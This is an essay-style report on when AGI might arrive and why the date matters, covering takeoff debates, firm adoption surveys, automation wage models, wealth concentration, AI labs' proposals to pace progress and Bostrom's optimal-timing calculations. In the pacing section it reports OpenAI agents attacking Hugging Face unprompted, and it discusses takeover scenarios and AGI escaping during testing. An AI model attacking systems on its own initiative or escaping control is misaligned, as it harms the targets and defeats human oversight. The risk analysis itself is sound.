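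Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research can speed up without limit. Some capabilities may require data from real interactions with people, computing power is expensive, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and ignore others that could lead to breakthroughs. They also think a better-designed system would still face obstacles outside it. But they accept in AI Snake Oil that they could be wrong about self-improvement, and that it might cause some sudden effects even if AI still spread slowly. They therefore consider early warning systems for self-improvement important.

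Disputes over takeoff speed are confusing because writers measure different intervals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence and calls takeoff slow if it takes decades or longer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be faster than anything in economic history. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 per cent.

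In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra argues that most disagreement about AI risk now comes from different estimates of these intervals. A decade ago, people who worried about AI and people who didn't tended to disagree about when AGI would arrive. Today many of those who aren't worried also expect it within ten years, but Cotra suspects they expect the world to be transformed only much later.

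To make the disagreement concrete, she asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year. She describes three answers:

- **Fast takeoff:** AI improves itself through software alone and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology changes little during those months, but then advances by centuries in months, weeks or even days.
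- **Slow takeoff:** AI has to automate its whole supply chain, including physical work, before it can improve itself very quickly. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.
- **No takeoff:** research goes modestly faster, or AI merely prevents a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

A six-month lead in AI matters little if AI only keeps economic growth at 2 per cent, but if that lead becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, one country could impose its will on all the others. The case for slowing AI down is also clearer if takeoff is fast, because a slowdown could give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200.

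Cotra is probably right that this interval matters more to the debate than the date of AGI does. But her claim about what sceptics believe is a guess, without a survey to support it. The two sides also disagree about more than timing. Narayanan and Kapoor think controlling advanced AI is not particularly hard, and someone could share that view while expecting a very fast transformation. Another person could expect slow diffusion and still fear what a terrorist group might do with a capable system.

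Differing definitions also make the disagreement look larger than it is. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often use a milder definition, which makes the interval between "AGI" and superintelligence look longer than it would under a stricter one.

### What firms report

Recent surveys show that many firms use AI but few have seen large effects. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarises the broadest of these surveys, a study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. Researchers questioned executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 90 per cent reported that it had not affected employment over the previous three years, and 89 per cent reported no effect on productivity. On average, the executives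 expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

Small American businesses show a similar gap between using AI and depending on it. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its small-business training programme. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), the share using AI had risen from 56 per cent in 2024 to 86 per cent, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among users, 84 per cent reported no change in their workforce, 6 per cent had cut jobs and 5 per cent had added them. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), 86 per cent of users relied on standalone chatbots and only 18 per cent used agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Owners who sought out a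 training programme are probably keener on new methods than most, so typical small businesses may well be further behind.

Workers' survey answers help explain why widespread AI use has had little visible effect. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos, which found that half of workers at small businesses used AI. Only 6 per cent of those users said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement. When AI saved them time, 28 per cent used some of it to avoid extra hours and 23 per cent for breaks or personal tasks. These gains benefit workers but don't appear in the firm's output.

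All these figures are self-reported and depend heavily on the question. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. In late 2025 their answers implied an employment-weighted rate of 11 per cent, while a separate survey found that 37 per cent of Americans used generative AI at work, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*. Changes within one survey are more informative than comparisons between surveys. Mint took the late-2025 figures as a sign that adoption was stalling, but adoption among Goldman Sachs' former trainees kept rising, from 77 per cent in 2025 to 86 per cent in 2026.

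This pattern resembles the gap in intensity of use that Comin and Mestieri found between countries. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, but it also fits the fast view, because nobody who holds that view claims that today's chatbots can reorganise a firm. Both views can explain several more years of weak effects, so a better test would be whether firms fully integrate each new generation of AI faster than the last. If they do, that would suggest that more capable systems help with their own adoption.

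### What the laboratories report

If AI research is starting to automate itself, the signs should appear inside AI companies long before they appear in national statistics. Sarma and colleagues warn that most evidence of this kind comes from the companies' own researchers, who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. The companies also own the best data, such as internal productivity measures and records of who wrote which code. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, the model it released in February 2026, as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself", a claim that outsiders cannot easily check. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. The prediction does not cover what that workforce would achieve.

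People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers using the AI tools of early 2025 took 19 per cent longer over their work but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. Today's tools are much better, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date. Their mistake is still a good reason not to rely on researchers' impressions of their own speed.

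Even an accurate figure for the share of research that AI does would not show that progress is accelerating. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may need more and more automation just to maintain the current pace as the remaining problems get harder. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is uncertain, but it is more useful here because it concerns progress itself and comes from outside the company.

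If the estimate is roughly right and other firms are integrating AI no faster than before, the gap between what AI can do and what most organisations do with it is growing. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect society to take decades to close this gap. On Cotra's fast view, much of it could close within a few years, once AI can do the integration work and build the machines that physical jobs require.

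## Wages and ownership in models of automation

AGI's effect on wages is one of the main ways its arrival date could matter to most people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents an economic model comparing different arrival dates. It defines AGI as AI that can perform every task people can, a stricter standard than doing nearly all cognitive work.

### How the model works

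Korinek and Suh break all work down into very small tasks. Teaching economics involves recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. They rank the tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. Walking over rough ground takes far more computation than adding up a column of numbers, although people find walking easier. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity and none above it. That level rises exponentially over time, as computing power has.

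Production uses labour and capital, which here means computers, robots and other machines. A unit of labour and a unit of capital are equally productive at any task machines can do, but only labour can do the rest. Firms need all the tasks done, and doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another.

Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and A the general level of productivity. While labour is scarce, people do only the tasks that machines can't. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations,

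output = A / [a² / K + (1 − a)² / L]

wage = [output × (1 − a) / L]² / A.

Automation raises the wage by increasing output, because plentiful machines take over tasks from scarce workers. But it also lowers the wage by shrinking (1 − a), the share of tasks left for people. Workers crowd into those tasks, where each extra worker adds less output. If capital stays fixed, the wage first rises with automation and later falls.

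Labour stays scarce only while

K / L > a / (1 − a).

When capital per worker is below that level, there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone. Some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and competition lowers the wage to A, the amount a unit of capital earns.

Automation raises the return on capital, which encourages people to invest, and more capital raises the wage. Wages therefore depend on how fast people build machines relative to how fast they automate tasks. The table gives wages as a percentage of their starting level, calculated from the formulas with Korinek and Suh's starting values: A is 0.5, labour is 1, capital is 4.6 and machines can do 60.8 per cent of tasks.

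| Tasks machines can do | Starting capital | Twice the capital | Ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | 100 | 146 | 209 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 | 490 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 | 468 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

When machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, wages fall to less than half their starting level if the capital stock hasn't grown, but rise to nearly five times their starting level if it has grown tenfold. When machines can do every task, wages collapse even if there is more capital, because firms no longer need people for anything. Korinek and Suh prove that this happens however much households save.

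AI that does 90 per cent of tasks could therefore make workers much richer, while AI that does every task makes them poorer. A system could meet many definitions of AGI while wages are still rising.

### Whether the tasks run out

In the long run, wages depend on whether there is a most complex task. Suppose first that there isn't, and that the share of tasks left for people shrinks by m per cent every year without ever reaching zero. In Korinek and Suh's model, the fastest that capital can grow in the long run is

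(A − depreciation − impatience) / 2 = (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 18 per cent a year.

Depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year, impatience is the return people require before they will put off consumption, and the 2 reflects how strongly they prefer steady consumption. The race then has three possible results:

| Yearly fall in the share of human tasks (m) | Long-run growth of wages |
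|---|---|
| Up to 9% | 2 × m |
| From 9% to 18% | 2 × (18% − m) |
| Above 18% | none, after a fall to A |

When the pace of automation is 1 per cent, which Korinek and Suh call business as usual, wages grow by 2 per cent a year indefinitely. At 15 per cent, wages grow by 6 per cent a year and output by 18 per cent, so workers get richer while their share of income falls towards zero. (The paper states that the share approaches one in this middle range, but its proof implies zero.) Full automation never arrives in any of these cases, so the outcome for workers depends on the pace of automation.

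If the brain's abilities are finite, there is a most complex task that humans can do, and machines will eventually be able to do it too. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, gives the argument for this view that the brain is a physical device that processes information, and that by many measures the computational complexity of leading AI systems is already close to the brain's. This makes a limit to the complexity of human tasks plausible but doesn't show how close machines are to it, since nobody has measured the complexity of all human tasks.

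Korinek and Suh also simulate a mixed scenario, in which AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves an endless series of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start growing again around year nine, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce.

In newer models, wages can also rise while labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share in the United States fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019, and estimates that further automation would lower the share but raise average wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds the same pattern if labour and AI are complements, but wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for labour. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), wage gains eventually disappear without added capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) concludes that labour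 income can survive even as the share of tasks done by people approaches zero, if capital grows fast enough or technology makes the remaining workers productive enough.

### AGI in five years or in twenty

Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after five years and after twenty, a range they take from a guess the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. If the count starts then, AGI arrives in 2028 or 2043. Korinek gave each of these scenarios, and a third business-as-usual scenario, a probability above 10 per cent.

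| | Business as usual | AGI after 20 years | AGI after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages at first | rise | rise slightly | rise briefly |
| Wages collapse | never | in the last few years before AGI | after about 3 years |
| Final wage, as a share of the starting wage | no limit | 36% | 36% |
| Long-run growth of output | about 2% a year | 18% a year | 18% a year |

If AGI arrives later, the economy has more time to build capital before machines can do most tasks. In the five-year scenario, machines can do 84 per cent of tasks by year 3. If labour is just ceasing to be scarce at that point, there are about 5.4 units of capital per worker, up from 4.6 at the start. In the twenty-year scenario, machines reach 84 per cent in year 12, nine years later. Labour's share of income starts to fall rapidly after about year 14. Labour is still scarce at that point only if there are more than 7.5 units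 of capital per worker.

Once automation is complete, the date no longer affects wages, which equal A in both scenarios (0.5, compared with about 1.4 at the start). The date still affects output, because an economy that starts growing at 18 per cent a year fifteen years earlier could be up to 15 times as large in a given later year.

The delay is also worth a lot to people working during the transition. If wages stay near their starting level until year 14 instead of collapsing in year 3, a worker earns the old wage for eleven more years and makes about seven years' pay more than they would have at the final wage.

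A later arrival would also give workers more time to acquire capital. A worker who saves a tenth of the starting wage each year would have, before interest, 0.42 units of capital after three years and 1.96 after fourteen. Under full automation each unit earns 0.4 a year after depreciation, so three years of saving would bring in 0.17 a year and fourteen years 0.79, which replaces most of the 0.9 lost in wages. In this example the date matters a great deal, but only to people who can save and can buy the kind of capital that AI makes profitable.

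### What could change the final wage

The fall to 36 per cent depends on productivity, A, staying constant. If AI also automates research, A rises and the final wage rises with it. In one version of the model, this growth is self-reinforcing, and output and wages become infinite in finite time. Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to stop this eventually.

Scarce resources also make workers worse off. When Korinek and Suh assume that a tenth of all income goes to the owners of something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even under business as usual, because capital can't keep growing fast enough to match the pace of automation.

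The exact wage also depends on A, which measures how productive machines are when they work alone. Setting A at 0.5 means that a unit of capital produces half its own value every year, a high return chosen to illustrate the model.

Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek gives priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and enough of these "nostalgic" jobs could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's twenty-year scenario, a government that cared only about wage growth would let automation run freely until year 14 and then slow it so that wages kept growing exponentially. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would forgo almost all the output it could have had. Limiting automation in this way would do more for wages than a later AGI would, since even a fifteen-year delay leaves the final wage unchanged. But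 the model has only one economy, and a real government would have to stop firms from moving the work abroad.

### The same output under different owners

Korinek and Suh's model has a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, the household's income from capital rises by more than its wages fall, so it is better off. The model can therefore show what happens to wages but not who becomes poor.

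In practice, ownership is very unequal. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that in 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of the public stocks that households held. The next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent owned 6 per cent, and the bottom half owned 1 per cent.

The example below applies those shares to 100 people in Korinek and Suh's economy. At the start, output per person is 2.14 and the wage is 1.40. After full automation there are 19 units of capital per person, so output per person is 0.5 × (19 + 1) = 10. Of this, 0.5 is wages and 9.5 is income from capital, before any allowance for replacing worn-out machines.

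| Income per person | Before AGI | After AGI, same owners | After AGI, equal ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 | 41.0 | 513.5 | 10 |
| Next 9 | 4.6 | 41.7 | 10 |
| Next 40 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Bottom 50 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 10 |
| **Average** | **2.1** | **10** | **10** |

The two cases have the same technology, wage and arrival date, but differ in ownership. If ownership stays the same, average income rises almost fivefold, but half the population loses half its income. If ownership is equal, the income of the bottom half rises sevenfold.

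A transfer of 3.6 per cent of total output would restore the bottom half's old income. Korinek argues more generally that replacing scarce workers with plentiful machines causes both the takeoff in output and the collapse in wages, so it should be possible to design institutions that compensate workers out of the gains.

The example exaggerates how concentrated ownership is, because stocks are more concentrated than other wealth. Yet housing, the other main asset of poorer households, may not help them much. Trammell and Patel point out that it makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to building computers or robots.

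### Whether ownership would keep concentrating

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, take their argument from Thomas Piketty, who claimed that inequality grows without limit unless war or redistribution interrupts it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines have needed workers. When the rich accumulated more machines, each machine earned them less and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports the view that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

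Full automation would remove this correction. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If nearly all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth. Inequality could then keep rising, because the rich save more and can invest in promising private companies that small savers can't. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a similar process, in which random growth in fortunes concentrates wealth at the top.

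Trammell and Patel don't forecast when AGI will arrive, but their argument gives the date some importance. They conclude that nearly everything will eventually belong to the heirs of those who are richest at the transition, and the date determines who those people are. The date could also affect inequality between countries. For about 75 years poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, mainly by making better use of their workers. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end under full automation, leaving countries' relative incomes roughly in proportion to the capital they start with. If they are right, each extra decade of catching up before AGI could permanently improve a poor country's position.

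Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not approach 100 per cent. It could settle at 70 per cent, with workers earning the other 30 per cent of national income. For the share to keep rising towards 100 per cent while workers still earn something, capital has to grow without limit. The return on new machines must therefore always exceed depreciation plus the return savers require. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes existing machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want 3 per cent, capital must earn more than 33 per cent a year forever.

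In Korinek and Suh's formula, raising depreciation from 10 to 30 per cent cuts long-run growth from 18 to 8 per cent a year. With depreciation at 30 per cent and A at 0.3 instead of 0.5, capital would eventually stop growing, and labour would keep some share of income even under full automation. Albrecht is right that capital's share reaches 100 per cent only under strong assumptions. But the bottom half in the ownership example loses out when capital's share is 95 per cent, so people without capital are at risk even if it never reaches 100.

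Others doubt that labour would lose its value. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that people will still prefer human-made content and human company, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human performers could in principle push labour's share of income towards 100 per cent. Machine-made goods would become so plentiful that people would place little value on having more, while the number of performers would stay fixed.

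Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to end up near zero. Spending could also go to land, military equipment and extra years of life, and people who attend a concert give up time they could spend on other entertainment that may be far better. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation currently total less than 0.6 per cent of the American economy. Trammell thinks wages could still rise even if labour's share falls, because robots won't outperform people by the same margin at everything.

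### Property and politics

All these calculations take political institutions as given. Korinek and Suh assume that markets are competitive and efficient, and that owners always receive the income from their capital. Trammell and Patel discuss politics more. They think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. They also think democracy could survive after labour loses its economic value, though not by default.

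Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that extreme inequality follows from their premises, but he disputes the premises that people will keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, that people rather than AI systems will own most capital, and that anyone will respect a claim to own a galaxy. He thinks that if those premises held, a very small tax could make everyone rich, and he doesn't regard the remaining inequality as a problem in itself, though Patel does.

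Mowshowitz's objection also applies to the ownership example. The 3.6 per cent transfer would cost little, but the model doesn't explain why a government would make it once it no longer depended on its citizens' work. The worker who spends fourteen years buying capital faces a similar risk, because those savings are worth something only if courts and governments still enforce the worker's claim to them.

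## What extra years before AGI could buy, and what they cost

Extra years before AGI could give workers more time to save money and society more time to make AI less dangerous. Researchers could work longer on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Legislators would have more time to pass laws, and governments would have more time to negotiate limits that rival countries could verify. If capabilities also grew more gradually, people would probably get more warning, because badly behaved systems would cause accidents while they were still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

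During a delay, people could also die of diseases that AGI might have helped cure. Whether a later AGI is better therefore depends on how much safer each extra year would make it and how many such deaths would occur in the meantime.

### What people inside the AI companies want

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, so that society has the option later, but they didn't ask for a pause.

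AI companies might all be safer if everyone slowed down, but each is reluctant to slow down alone because it would fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown. One reason he gave was that AI had improved much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

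He proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check how it trains and tests its models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training new models throughout.

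Amodei believes that an "extra year or two" before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used it to advance alignment. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Learning about alignment from them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do both, so researchers can study these behaviors. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants companies to use the time to operate more carefully, study what happens inside their models and test them for longer.

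If Amodei is right, an extra year added in 2027 could be worth far more than one added in 2015. But he doesn't estimate how far the risk would fall, and others think a year or two is much too short. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks it would probably require an international agreement.

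### How much time they have gained so far

Amodei's proposal won more support from his competitors than from governments. According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed it, and OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. American state politicians were more sympathetic. Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, the sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI had written a letter calling on the companies to agree immediately on a way to pace their work (New York State Assembly, 2026).

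In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (30 November 2026) reported that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He also welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

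Amodei now wants a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. It has also postponed initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

Lifland estimates how far the two waiting periods would push back the automation of work:

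| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

He estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. All these figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the AI Futures Project has recently revised its forecasts sharply. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

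Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level of capability, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Lifland's estimate is lower, probably because a company can continue its research with the previous model while it waits.

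Even the proposed law, which Congress has not passed, would therefore gain at most about five months of the year or two that Amodei wants. Outsiders also can't easily check what Anthropic has done voluntarily. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts.

### If extra years brought no progress

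Some people who fear superintelligence think the danger doesn't depend on when it arrives. They argue that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human system safe, so building one would be as dangerous in twenty years as in five. If AI progress stalled for a decade, humanity would face the same problem ten years later. On this view, it matters only that superintelligence will probably arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today and that safety work can start now.

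This is true only if the extra years bring no progress. Suppose that building superintelligence in five years would carry a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. If safety work then removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the risk will be 23 per cent after another fifteen years. If it removes 10 per cent a year, the risk will be about 10 per cent.

The argument also undermines itself. Starting safety research today is worthwhile only if research can reduce the risk, and twenty years of useful research should reduce it more than five. Even people who consider disaster almost certain seem to accept this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI with no end date, but Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. He also notes their suggestion of creating genetically engineered geniuses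 to help humanity do it safely, a plan that would need decades.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. If researchers can learn little until they have models close to AGI, as Amodei thought in 2023, then a long lull in AI progress would delay AGI without making it much safer. Waiting could even increase the danger if chips kept getting cheaper and more groups could afford to build superintelligence. How much the date matters to safety therefore depends on what people can learn and do in the extra years.

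### The point of no return

Extra time is useful only while people can still change what happens. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the most important date is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes, might become visible only years later. Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, gives three examples of how it could already be too late:

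- A company has built a superhuman AGI and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems are making so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, while capabilities improve much faster than safety.
- AI systems that are good at little except persuasion have made politics so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously.

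In the second and third examples, the point of no return comes before anyone has built AGI. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2035, but the AI industry would become too powerful to regulate in 2031. Slowing research from 2032 so that AGI arrives in 2037 would add two years in which nobody could do much. Preventing the industry from gaining that much political power would be more useful, even if AGI still arrived in 2035.

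Institutions therefore help determine how much time society has and how it uses that time. The point of no return is hard to plan around because people might not notice when they passed it. Kokotajlo also accepts that there may be no single day when this happens. People could lose their influence gradually over several years, and this may already have begun. In that case, the same action would be worth more if taken earlier, but no particular year would be a deadline.

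### The cost of waiting

Bostrom makes the most detailed case for a short delay. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient might die in surgery, but will die of the disease without it. The patient could wait for a better surgeon, but might die first. A delay could likewise lead to more deaths, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases.

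Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, so extinction is bad only because it would kill everyone now alive. He treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event that either goes well or kills everyone at once, and he doesn't distinguish precisely between superintelligence and AGI.

He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. The quality of life is q₀ without superintelligence and q₁ with it. Launching increases people's expected quality-adjusted years of life if

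x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If quality of life stayed the same, someone who only wanted to maximise expected years of life should accept any risk of extinction below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent.

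The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent. The acceptable risk also falls if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom uses a yearly discount rate of 3 per cent in many of his later calculations. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 present years and 40 are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk is 44 per cent. Bostrom also acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

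### How long to wait

In practice people can launch later, after more work on safety. Each year of waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but some people die before they can benefit. If catastrophe risk falls at a steady proportional rate s, and future years count as much as present ones, Bostrom's assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s).

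For example, if the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year, s is about 0.105 and it is best to launch when the risk falls to 19 per cent. The table shows the results of this rule for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
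| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When risk starts at 50 per cent, it makes sense to wait longest if safety improves at a moderate rate. People gain too little by waiting if safety improves very slowly, while they don't need to wait long if it improves very quickly. Someone who is very worried about superintelligence can therefore still want it immediately if they think nobody will make it much safer.

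These waits are probably too short, because in the model everyone has the same chance of dying each year. A life expectancy of 40 years then means that 2.5 per cent of people die in the first year. The actual share is less than 1 per cent of the world's population (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), since most people are still far from old age. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, using realistic death rates lengthens the best wait from 8 months to roughly ten years. Bostrom's method can therefore support a long delay even when only existing people count.

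The answer also depends on other assumptions. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, people should launch sooner. If medicine were about to slow ageing without AGI, they could reasonably wait much longer. The best date also differs between people. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from a risky launch and more to lose from waiting than someone young and comfortable, so giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch.

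### Reaching AGI quickly and then pausing

Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time until AGI exists from any pause between then and its full deployment. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work with theories and weaker systems. Once it exists, they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with their research. He expects very fast progress on safety for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

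An invented example shows why this favours a late pause. Suppose safety work reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year before AGI and by 80 per cent in the first year after it. Delaying AGI by five years would reduce the risk by 41 per cent, while pausing for one year after AGI arrives would reduce it by 80 per cent in a fifth of the time. For many of the cases he models, Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it. An earlier arrival could then be good for safety, if people used the time gained for the pause.

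This advice works only if someone can pause at that moment. In Kokotajlo's first example, rivals are about to release their own systems, so one company's pause would achieve little. Bostrom thinks a pause after AGI may be easier to choose than a later arrival date, because competition and technical difficulty largely determine when AGI arrives. But competition could also prevent the pause, because a company that had raced to AGI would probably have rivals close behind.

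The model also assumes that the danger comes at deployment, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any public launch. If an AGI could escape while researchers were still testing it, pausing before deployment would leave much of the risk in place. Amodei and Bostrom agree that researchers learn most from studying real systems. Amodei thinks today's models are already advanced enough to justify slowing down, while Bostrom expects the greatest gains once AGI exists. If Amodei is right, companies can make much of that progress before they build anything as dangerous as AGI.

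### If future generations count

The case for waiting becomes much stronger if the lives of people not yet born count too. Humanity can survive the deaths during a delay, but extinction would prevent every future generation from existing. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that, on this view, even very long delays could in theory be best if they reduced the risk of extinction.

The main danger of waiting is then that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, permanently ruins civilisation first. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, people should wait until the proportional gain in safety from another year is no larger than this background risk. If h is the yearly background risk, and the future is so valuable that the years before launch hardly count, the best time to launch is when the risk from superintelligence has fallen to

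h / (h + s).

Suppose h is 0.1 per cent a year and superintelligence starts with a 50 per cent risk. If safety work reduces that risk by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about 38 years when future people count too, compared with 9 years in the table, which counts only existing people. If safety work reduces the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait rises to about 170 years, whereas in the table it falls to zero.

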